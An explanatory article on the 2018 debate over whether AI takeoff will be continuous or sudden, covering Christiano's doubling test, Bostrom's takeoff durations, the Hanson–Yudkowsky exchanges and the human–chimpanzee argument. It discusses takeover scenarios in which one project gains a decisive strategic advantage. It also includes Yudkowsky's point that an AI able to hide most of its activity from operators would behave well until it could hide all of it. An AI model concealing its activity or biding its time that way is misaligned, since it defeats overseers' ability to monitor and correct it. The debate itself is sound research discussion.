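# The 2018 case for continuous AI takeoff and its reception among safety researchers

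## What AI takeoff means, and what safety researchers assumed before 2018

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to being superintelligent. AI safety researchers have argued about its speed since at least 2008. For about a decade, many of them planned for a sudden takeoff, in which one project builds a machine that improves itself and within hours, or at most a few years, nobody else can catch up. On 24 February 2018, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace each published doubts about this scenario. Christiano, a safety researcher at the AI laboratory OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a continuous acceleration across the wider world was more likely than a breakthrough inside a small group. Grace led AI Impacts, a small research group that gathers evidence about how AI is likely to develop. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she introduced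 a collection of arguments for a sudden jump and reported finding none of them very compelling.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person, or than all of humanity together, at nearly all of that work. In most accounts of a sudden takeoff, AI gets from one to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, in a passage that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014). Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If that happened inside a single project, the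 project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others.

Much of the argument concerns growth rates, which are usually expressed as doubling times, or how long a quantity takes to double. Savings that earn 3% a year double in a little over 23 years. At 19% they double in four years, and at 100% in one. World output was doubling about every 25 years when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in 2022. If it doubled every four years instead, the economy would grow to eight times its size during a child's twelve years of school. Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff compares a doubling over four years with a doubling within one.

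Economic doubling times have shortened before. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimated that the human economy took about 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. (The world economy as a whole takes longer than 6.3 years to double because, in Hanson's model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry.) Bostrom points out that another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

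### The expectation of a single sudden jump

The best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), MIRI dates from 2000 and was Yudkowsky's idea. In Häggström's summary of the scenario, people build an AI that is better than they are at general reasoning, including at building AI. It builds a smarter AI, and the process repeats until, within weeks or even hours, it produces a machine that can take over the world. Alexander attributes a wider range to Yudkowsky, from a few hours to a few years depending on where one starts counting, but not decades.

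Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, used a bond to explain how an AI's self-improvement could compound. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. On Yudkowsky's account, human brains have stayed much the same while the stock of knowledge they work on has grown. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would use each gain to improve the thinking that produces the next. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to stop, because improvements no longer yielded further improvements, or to run away, an outcome nicknamed "FOOM". Intermediate growth, at a pace people could follow, would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A reader objected in the comments that compound growth has no such threshold. The growth rate can take any value, so the equation can't be used to predict the speed of takeoff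 until someone estimates that rate.

Yudkowsky had other reasons that did not depend on self-improvement. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their lineages split only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ enormously. Yudkowsky took this as only a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold past which abilities jump. He also thought computing hardware had advanced far ahead of AI theory, so the first program to get thinking right might start with far more computing power than it needed.

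Hanson disputed all this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where both men wrote, and MIRI later collected the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. The team produced a working hypertext system and demonstrated video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without becoming dominant. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs should escape that need. Yudkowsky replied that all earlier progress, including science and writing, had changed what people knew but not the brains that made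 the discoveries, so past growth curves were a poor guide to a machine that can redesign itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson called the opposing scenario a "brain in a box in a basement" and said that such a box could outgrow the whole world only if there were a great many powerful insights into the design of minds for it to find. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough, given how little human brains differ from chimpanzee brains. Hanson still gave the scenario a small chance and was glad that somebody was working on it. His own growth figures allowed for an economy that doubles in weeks, but he doubted that the growth would happen in one place. He pointed out that the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had gained only a modest advantage, because others could copy them and because they needed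 others to trade with.

### Bostrom's three durations

The most widely used terms for takeoff speed come from Bostrom's book. He classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly matching an ordinary adult to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present humanity.

| Bostrom's label | Duration | What people could do about it | Projects taking off at once |
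|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on what they had prepared beforehand | Almost certainly one |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and tools, without time to build new ones | One or several |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties | Very likely several |

These labels clash with later usage. The slow takeoff that Christiano defended in 2018 would play out over a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Measuring takeoff from human parity also leaves out whatever weaker AI has done to the world before then, and Christiano would place most of the disagreement in that earlier period.

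Bostrom judged his own slow category improbable, and his reasoning starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow around the human level, first because a promising machine attracts money and researchers, and later because the machine helps improve itself. At a point he called the crossover, the machine contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else together. He also thought recalcitrance could fall at about the same time. A machine that had just learned to read well could learn from the internet, its owners could buy it more hardware, or one missing insight could make many finished parts work together.

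Bostrom used an example to illustrate how much the feedback adds. In it, steady outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and improvement keeps getting easier at the rate this implies. Once the system's own effort equals the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of that point. Bostrom said that nobody yet knew the shape of the recalcitrance curve. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely, though he could not rule out a slow one.

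Even a takeoff of moderate length could leave one project in sole control. In six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the runner-up was between one month and five years behind the leader. If the leader in AI is six months ahead, and takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, the leader will have strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought such a gap would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

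### Doubts among researchers before 2018

Grace ran an online reading group on the book in the autumn of 2014. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace (2014) laid out Bostrom's case in ten steps and said she did not think it held. She found one step most open to dispute, the claim that rapid progress around the human level would either be explosive in itself or bring the crossover close. She tested it with an example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A company would have to supply far more of its own inputs than that before this feedback sped up its progress much. Grace also noted that Hanson had reviewed the book and again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world.

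One commenter on her post questioned the idea of untapped resources, asking why a human-level machine that could read very fast would not have already read most of the internet while it was less capable and still learning to read. The same problem applied to cheap hardware, since builders would presumably have bought plenty of it as their machines improved. This objection is close to the core of Christiano's later argument, because both describe AGI as the end of a long effort by people who were already using whatever worked.

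Christiano joined the reading group a week later. In the comments under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, he noted that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became ten thousand times more productive, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So by 2014 he already thought that whether AI would give someone decisive power depended on whether its capabilities jumped suddenly, though he had not yet published a full case that such jumps were unlikely.

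By the end of 2017, Yudkowsky had written the 2008 posts and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long technical report from 2013 on the returns to investment in intelligence. Hanson had written his half of the debate and the review, and Grace had written her notes on Bostrom. AI Impacts had begun looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies in 2015.

### Why the speed mattered

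If AI transforms the world gradually, people will see it coming. They can test machines somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones, find out which safety methods fail, and involve governments in time. The outcome then depends on competition among many companies and states. Alexander describes this as a muddle, with nobody in charge and many chances to influence events. If AI arrives in a sudden jump, the safety methods must be ready beforehand and work the first time, and whoever controls the first such machine may decide the outcome for everyone. Alexander concludes that the more gradual the takeoff, the less sense it makes to perfect every technical detail in advance and the more sense it makes to build influence over government and corporate policy.

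These stakes could lead a researcher to plan for a sudden takeoff without thinking it more likely than a gradual one. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, made this argument explicitly. A takeoff lasting years or decades would alarm the public and might draw in hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, so one more early study would add little. A takeoff lasting days, weeks or months would leave the world with roughly the safety work it already had, so an early study could matter a great deal. They therefore advised researchers to push for a gradual takeoff wherever they had any influence, but to aim their technical work at a sudden one. They thought the AGI safety community was already following the second piece of advice.

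That makes it hard to tell how many researchers expected a sudden takeoff and how many were only preparing for the possibility. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expected many sectors of society to adjust together as AI advanced incrementally, so the sudden view was never universal. Grace had the impression in 2018 that a lot of people who had thought about the matter saw at least a substantial probability of a "local takeoff", one confined to a small group or a single system. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, likewise reported that lots of people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him, though he did not feel he really understood their view. Both were describing colleagues they knew rather than reporting survey results.

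## Christiano's definition of slow takeoff and his main argument, February 2018

In *Takeoff speeds*, published on his blog, The Sideways View, Christiano defined slow takeoff so that people could tell from economic statistics, in the years before superintelligence, which kind of takeoff was under way. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He similarly expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two.

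### The doubling test

The definition is easier to picture as annual growth, here assuming that growth is steady throughout the interval.

| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years | about 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The world economy is near the first row. To pass the test, it would have to grow by an average of 19% a year for four years before its first year of 100% growth. Growth can be uneven within the four years because only the total counts. The two invented paths below both start from an output of 100.

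| Year | Growth, gradual path | Output | Growth, abrupt path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 35% | 178 | 5% | 111 |
| 4 | 60% | 285 | 30% | 145 |
| 5 | 110% | 599 | 120% | 319 |

On the gradual path, output has grown 2.85-fold by the time the explosive fifth year begins, so the takeoff is slow. On the abrupt path, it has grown only 1.45-fold, short of the required doubling, so the takeoff is fast. People would still get some warning, since a year of 30% growth for the whole world would be extraordinary.

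The two intervals must not overlap. On the abrupt path, output triples between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, but most of that increase comes in year 5. If overlapping intervals counted, almost any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling, and hardly any takeoff would qualify as fast.

The four-year doubling can come well before the one-year doubling, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, ran into this when he searched economic history for periods in which output doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over four times as many. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, so the medieval case did not technically qualify. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the apparent sudden acceleration was partly a recovery.

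A takeoff can also fail the test without any sudden jump. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argued that it is hard to draw a plausible curve on which AI noticeably raises world output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply, apparently by Christiano, offered a simple model in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1, so the total grew from 101 to 200 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow.

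If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only 12.5. Over the four years before that, the total has risen by only about an eighth, ignoring human growth. This takeoff is fast, although AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff in this model is almost exactly a tripling of AI output per year. In the reply, Christiano put the chance of failing the test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote the original essay, so even in 2018 he was far from certain that takeoff would be slow.

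### Larger effects, sooner

In what Christiano called a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the economy before the first real AGI arrives. He expected that merely very powerful AI might bring growth of about 50% a year, years before anything brought growth of 100%. In a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and output then doubles about every ten weeks. Weaker AI may have had significant effects by then, but these are negligible compared with those of the first real AGI. Given the same date for superintelligence, AI therefore changes the world more beforehand in a slow takeoff, even though the term can suggest that AI will matter less or arrive later.

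Christiano drew this as a graph, with the slow path above the fast one until both reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky disliked the graph. In September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on the essay, and he and Christiano then argued about it in the same chat. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous because it holds fixed the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable, which depends on what one believes about how AI improves. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, measured from today. In the graph Yudkowsky considered correct, the slow line starts to rise shortly before the fast line peaks and reaches its own peak later.

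Christiano compared two worlds in which superintelligence arrives at the same time, while Yudkowsky compared two forecasts made on the same day. Christiano's comparison is the useful one for someone who wants to know how much warning there will be. Someone wondering whether AI will upend the economy within five years would need Yudkowsky's, and could easily misread Christiano's as a prediction of an early boom.

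Seven years after the first arguments over the word "slow", *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* complained that people still used it for a takeoff that might be faster than a "fast" one. The post warned that policymakers would confuse how smooth a takeoff is with how soon it comes, and recommended "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Christiano also concluded that if weaker AI comes first, incredibly powerful AI will emerge in a world where strange things are already happening and probably everyone is already alarmed. Yudkowsky doubted that the alarm would do much good. He pointed out that governments had been alarmed about Covid, yet rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He added that this was a complaint about the essay's picture of society and did not bear on the speed of takeoff itself.

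### The argument from a slightly worse AI

Christiano's main argument is short:

1. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would also transform the world radically, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. So the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed.

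The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse AI, which must have had a slightly worse predecessor. Repeating the step gives a series of progressively weaker systems, each with somewhat less effect on the world, going back to present-day AI.

Christiano expected people to fund and use these weaker systems because doing so would be profitable. If a project could raise, say, $100 billion to train an AGI that could take over the world, he argued, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier and train an AGI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of absurd profits. He made the same argument about military power. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less at an earlier date, gained a large military advantage, and used it to seize what the later project had.

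The argument depends on investors knowing roughly where AI is heading. Christiano expected them to see AGI coming and invest heavily. By 2021 he pictured trillions of dollars going into AI research and development, compared with roughly $10 billion a year at the time, plus another $100 billion or so for hardware research.

The argument implies that the weaker system comes first, but the doubling test requires years between the two events. Halving a $100 billion budget every six months for four years reduces it to about $400 million. Few people would find it obvious that a $400 million system must already be setting off a doubling of the world economy. Yudkowsky similarly complained that Christiano's "before" meant five years before, when five days before would satisfy the premise just as well.

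Christiano estimated the interval a week later, in the September 2021 conversation that followed the commentary. He guessed from the pace of hardware and software progress that the time an AI would need to take off might halve every year. On that guess, a system that could take off in a month would exist about five years before one that could do it in a day. A system needing two years would exist about thirteen years before one needing two hours, so it would finish taking off long before the faster one appeared. Yudkowsky readily agreed that the two-year system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years ahead. With a shorter lead, the two-hour system would finish first. Christiano's argument depends mostly on the guess about halving, which he offered only as a natural extrapolation.

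### The appeal to accelerating growth

Growth of 50% or 100% a year may seem to need some break with the past. Christiano thought it did not, because over the long run economic growth has sped up. He called the pattern hyperbolic growth, and a simple equation shows how it differs from the exponential growth of a savings account:

growth rate = *a* × *Y*^*α*

Here *Y* is output and *a* is a constant. If *α* is zero, the growth rate never changes and every doubling takes equally long. If *α* is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes 2^−*α* times as long as the one before. With *α* equal to 1, a doubling over eight years is followed by doublings over four years, two years and one, which easily passes Christiano's test. Any economy that follows this equation passes if *α* is no more than 2, because each doubling then takes at least a quarter as long as the last.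 No real economy could follow the curve forever, since the doubling times shrink towards zero and output reaches infinity at a definite date. But an economy could still follow it from ordinary growth to annual doublings.

Long-run economic growth has roughly followed this pattern. David Roodman, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that the human economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. Output reached $74 trillion in 2019, twice its level in 2000. In his essay *1960*, Scott Alexander plotted the doubling times and found that for most of history they fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century.

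Growth stopped accelerating around 1960, however, which is why Alexander's full title calls the singularity cancelled. Christiano's forecast therefore depends on AI returning the economy to its older trend. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel also doubted the older trend. He found that one model of accelerating growth may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is estimated with more recent data. He also came to think it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition", a change from one kind of economy to another. If so, history contains a few shifts between modes of growth and offers less support for a single curve that AI would extend. The historical record makes very fast growth less outlandish, but it is weak evidence that a four-year doubling will come before a one-year doubling.

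### Whether a near-complete technology has a near-complete effect

Yudkowsky's strongest objection was to the claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. He accepted that someone could always look back on a fast takeoff and find earlier systems that in some sense foreshadowed the last one. But he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have far less than 10% of the impact.

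His clearest case was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite on a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile started a self-sustaining chain reaction, it could almost sustain one. Earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. A pile's output depends on how many neutrons each neutron produces, on average, in the next generation. If the number is 0.999, then 1,000 neutrons dwindle to practically nothing over 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they become about 22 million. A tiny difference in design therefore separates a pile that does almost nothing from one whose output grows until something stops it.

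Yudkowsky found the same pattern elsewhere. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. No company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas ended up with 10% of Amazon's market value. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also returned to his older example of chimpanzees and humans.

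Yudkowsky gave reasons why AI might have thresholds of this kind. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has good reason to behave well until it can hide all of it. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little, because testing and approval take up nearly all the time. He also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. A company might build a world-ending AI while its technology for a true self-driving car was still a few years from regulatory approval. He argued that these examples show a precursor can exist without a large early effect, so the effect can't be inferred from the precursor, but that a slow takeoff could still happen.

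In response to the argument about investors, he pointed out that a precursor could earn a great deal without coming close to meeting the doubling test. Somebody might get rich by selling superhuman translation for six months. A product that brought in $1 trillion a year would please any investor, but its revenue would equal less than 1.5% of world output in 2019.

The best reply came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who set out Christiano's position in a later session of the same debate. She said that new things do happen for the first time, but on a small scale and in poor prototypes. The Wright Flyer flew at Kitty Hawk in 1903, but aircraft changed the travel industry only after decades of investment. On this view, transformative AI had already had its Kitty Hawk moment with systems such as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped set off the boom in neural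 networks, and was now in the equivalent of aviation's later history. Cotra added that Christiano expected continuity in quantities that many people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The height flown was not one of these, because almost nobody was competing to improve it before 1903.

Christiano distinguished an innovation from an industry. The Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and as it did, aviation became an industry in which many firms pursued the same improvements. This reply also works well for Yudkowsky's commercial examples. Bitcoin and Amazon had no successful near-copies a year earlier, but both started out tiny and took years to become important, so their own early versions were the weak precursors. When one new firm takes most of a market, the effect on the whole economy can still be gradual. Yudkowsky conceded part of this,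 that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their crowning technology.

The atomic bomb fits the reply less well. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) traced its sudden advance to physics. Nuclear reactions store about a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between that a weaker bomb could use. Christiano treated the bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. Even so, he noted, the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought nuclear weapons would have needed a few more years and a few tens of billions more dollars to provide significantly more destruction or deterrence for the money.

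Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, objected to the comparison to aircraft. He argued that how weak a prototype is depends on the physics of the particular technology, so the Wright Flyer's weakness is little evidence about the first AGI. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the history of technology, including computer science, does provide some evidence. With thousands or millions of people contributing, he said, individual breakthroughs have mostly been small enough to average out. He added that self-improving AI could produce wild acceleration by itself, so a huge algorithmic jump at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

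Yudkowsky's final argument was that a well-funded field can still neglect particular approaches. The world was spending plenty on transport when the Wright brothers built the Flyer, and plenty on software when a DeepMind team of about fifteen built AlphaGo. Even if trillions of dollars were invested in AI, one group might spend a billion on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Christiano's argument rules that out only if investors have already recognised the right approach. Christiano replied that AlphaGo's gains came from a large laboratory taking on a problem previously left to individual programmers, and that such easy gains disappear once an industry has spent heavily on the problem. He also said that a jump in total research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

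The reply from aviation therefore makes a slow takeoff the more natural expectation for a technology that attracts heavy investment while it is still weak. But it cannot rule out a threshold like the one in the Chicago pile, where more investment beforehand would have bought more piles that did not work. Whether general intelligence has such a threshold depends on how minds work, and Yudkowsky thought the evidence from chimpanzees went a long way towards settling the question.

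## Whether general intelligence arrives all at once

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees suggests that general intelligence might arrive all at once. After only a few million years of separate evolution, humans have built nuclear reactors and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Proponents of a fast takeoff infer that a small change in the design of a mind can enormously change its abilities. If that is also true of AI, developers might spend years on a system of little practical use and then, after one or two more changes, have one that can do almost any intellectual work.

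This inference assumes that AI developers will follow a path similar to evolution's. Christiano and AI Impacts both disputed that assumption in 2018 with nearly the same argument.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano answered that natural selection had not favoured technology or science in chimpanzees. The abilities that help a chimpanzee survive and breed overlap only slightly with those needed to design tools, do research or build up knowledge over generations. A few simple changes might make chimpanzees far better at all of these, but such changes could fail to occur for millions of years because they brought little immediate advantage. Selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on knowledge that will help the group later. Once circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, they could improve very quickly.

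Unlike evolution, AI developers want useful systems from the start. If a simple change makes an AI much better at science, they have a strong reason to look for it while the rest of the system is still crude. Christiano therefore expected a chimpanzee-level AI to have much of the usefulness of a human-level one. His general rule was that an optimising process makes smooth progress on whatever it optimises, while everything else can change abruptly.

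AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the collection that Grace introduced in 2018, gave the same answer and added two doubts. Humans may not have outdone earlier hominids in short-term physical and social success by more than those hominids outdid the animals before them. Human dominance may also come less from cleverer individuals than from groups that share what they learn, especially through language. AI Impacts said the argument could become compelling if research showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, that evolution was at least indirectly selecting for those abilities, and that those abilities explain human success better than the sharing of innovations does.

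This answer weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. That conclusion also requires that useful intelligence improve in small steps when someone selects for it, and that developers do so.

### Ngo's two questions

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo examined both conditions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He focused on culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, because a primitive culture is easier to picture than a primitive science. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

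Ngo thought that chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but lack anything like language or teaching. Parrots can form words but also lack language. He considered three explanations for this.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until other abilities are close to human | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
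| Natural selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Christiano's answer is right |
| It is too complex for less capable brains to acquire | 15% | Some skills could come quickly once others are in place |

The 40% explanation draws on work by Lewis and Laland about how accurately animals copy one another. If a skill passes along a chain of learners and each copies it correctly with probability *p*, the first to get it wrong is, on average, number 1/(1 − *p*) in the chain. That is the tenth learner at 90% accuracy and the twentieth at 95%. The chain lengthens faster and faster as accuracy nears 100%, so a small gain in memory or attention could suddenly make culture worth having. A reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so a species whose copying improved might retain one more skill at a time. Ngo thought this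 a good point, but replied that accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

The 45% explanation depends on language needing a listener as well as a speaker. The first animal with a little language would gain nothing from it without others who understood it, and those listeners would have to trust it. Ngo doubted that this obstacle was large enough, because other kinds of cooperation have faced the same problem and spread anyway, probably starting among relatives. He still gave the explanation a high credence because he could imagine that deliberately breeding chimpanzees for a few thousand years would give them useful cultural skills.

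Ngo pointed out that a whole field of developers can overlook a good idea for a long time. AI researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. While an idea goes unnoticed, computing power gets cheaper. If computing power and insight can substitute for each other, cheaper computing keeps progress going between insights. If each makes the other more valuable, a late insight causes a bigger jump, because its discoverers can immediately apply it to far more hardware.

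Ngo also questioned whether developers select for usefulness at all. In modern machine learning, people choose a goal and a training method, and the training process works out the system's details. General usefulness is hard to score, so developers may train on whatever they can measure and hope that wider abilities follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3. This is a strong challenge to Christiano's answer, because his own rule allows abrupt changes in abilities that nobody is directly optimising. However, developers do compare finished systems and keep the more useful ones, so the field still selects for usefulness even where a single training run does not.

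One commenter argued that Ngo's figures should have moved him a long way towards expecting a fast takeoff. If Christiano's answer needs a yes to both questions, its chance of being right is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Ngo had moved only slightly, and explained that several levels down in an argument, people can no longer be sure they are arguing about the right thing, and many other considerations remain. The multiplication also assumes that the two questions are independent, but Ngo thought they were closely related.

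Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the questions missed the point. He argued that simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed, since humans evolved, and that developers do not have to be better optimisers than evolution. Even if they were just as bad, he would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AIs by their usefulness. Shah compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity. The student learns algebra quickly because of the physics, so a graph of the student's algebra skill would show a sudden jump. It would be odd to attribute the jump to a mistake in how the student had been learning algebra, because the student had been learning physics until then.

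Ngo then rephrased his first question, asking whether monkeys would reach a technological civilisation much more smoothly than humans did if breeders always selected those that seemed to be making the most progress towards one. Shah thought they would, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Shah is right that the target of selection matters more here than the skill of whoever is selecting. But the right target only ensures that developers will notice a small improvement in usefulness if one is available, and Christiano's argument also requires such improvements to exist most of the way to general intelligence.

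Ngo mentioned one reason to expect useful AIs that still lack some crucial ability. An animal has to do everything necessary for its survival, so a human who lacked a crucial ability would have died. But people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, so an incomplete AI can still earn money and attract investment.

### What humans show about possible minds

In his 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky argued that humans are evidence about AI regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Evolution got from an ape to a human by adding a fairly small number of genes. Selection had shaped the resulting brain for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but it could also master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear plant. Yudkowsky concluded that a small addition to some possible mind designs brings competence in a huge range of unfamiliar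 fields. What evolution was selecting for can explain why that addition took so long to find, but it doesn't make the effect any smaller.

Yudkowsky granted that progress towards general ability should look somewhat different from evolution when people aim for it, and that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, had already provided another route, producing systems that had learned many shallow patterns. He objected that Christiano went from "AI development is different from evolution" to "so AI will follow the usual smooth pattern" without describing any particular AI that would double the world economy in four years but be unable to go further.

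This rejoinder refutes the suggestion that the human example reveals little about intelligence. It shows that capability rises very steeply at some point, but takeoff speed also depends on what people build before they reach that point. Shallower systems with wide uses could transform the economy first. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people might build things other than humans first, and that these might be around for a few years.

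The human jump also depended partly on a limit that animals have and AI does not. An animal's genes pass on almost nothing of what it learned in life, so knowledge began to build up quickly only once culture could transmit it. A commenter in a later discussion saw no clear equivalent of this change in language models, which learn from the written record of human culture from the beginning. Another participant doubted that culture could be the whole explanation, because individual scientists and inventors have contributed so much.

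### The missing insight

If AI has a threshold, it might be a single idea, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". He thought that technologies had seldom depended on one and that AI applications in particular had relied relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky offered several counterexamples, including AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. But he attributed its success to DeepMind's skill at combining many existing pieces, which makes AlphaFold 2 better evidence that one laboratory can get well ahead than that one idea is enough.

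AI Impacts discussed the same possibility under the name "one algorithm". Intelligence might be simple, since evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed for the board game Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might already be the algorithm, in which case no insight would be missing and the remaining progress would depend largely on hardware. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet sudden jumps are rare. It would have found the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among innovations, and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps that its own search had missed.

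### Universality and understanding that "clicks"

Christiano calls an AI universal if it can keep learning by itself and reach any level of ability given enough time. Crossing this threshold would take an AI from needing outside help with every new subject to needing none. Christiano thought the change looked dramatic only to someone who pictured a weak AI as a person with an impairment that gradually disappears. He argued that if universality is very valuable, designers will accept a slower and more expensive system to get it early, so the first universal AI will be slow and weak. He believed people could already have built one in 2018 but had no reason to, because it would have been too slow to be useful.

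Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general AI would be cruder than an ape's brain was at the corresponding point, but he objected that this does not show how long it would stay weak. An exciting result might attract a hundred times as much computing power, and even a crude general AI could start out with abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic. Christiano's argument distinguishes universality from great power, but the time between them still depends on how quickly the system improves when people spend more on it.

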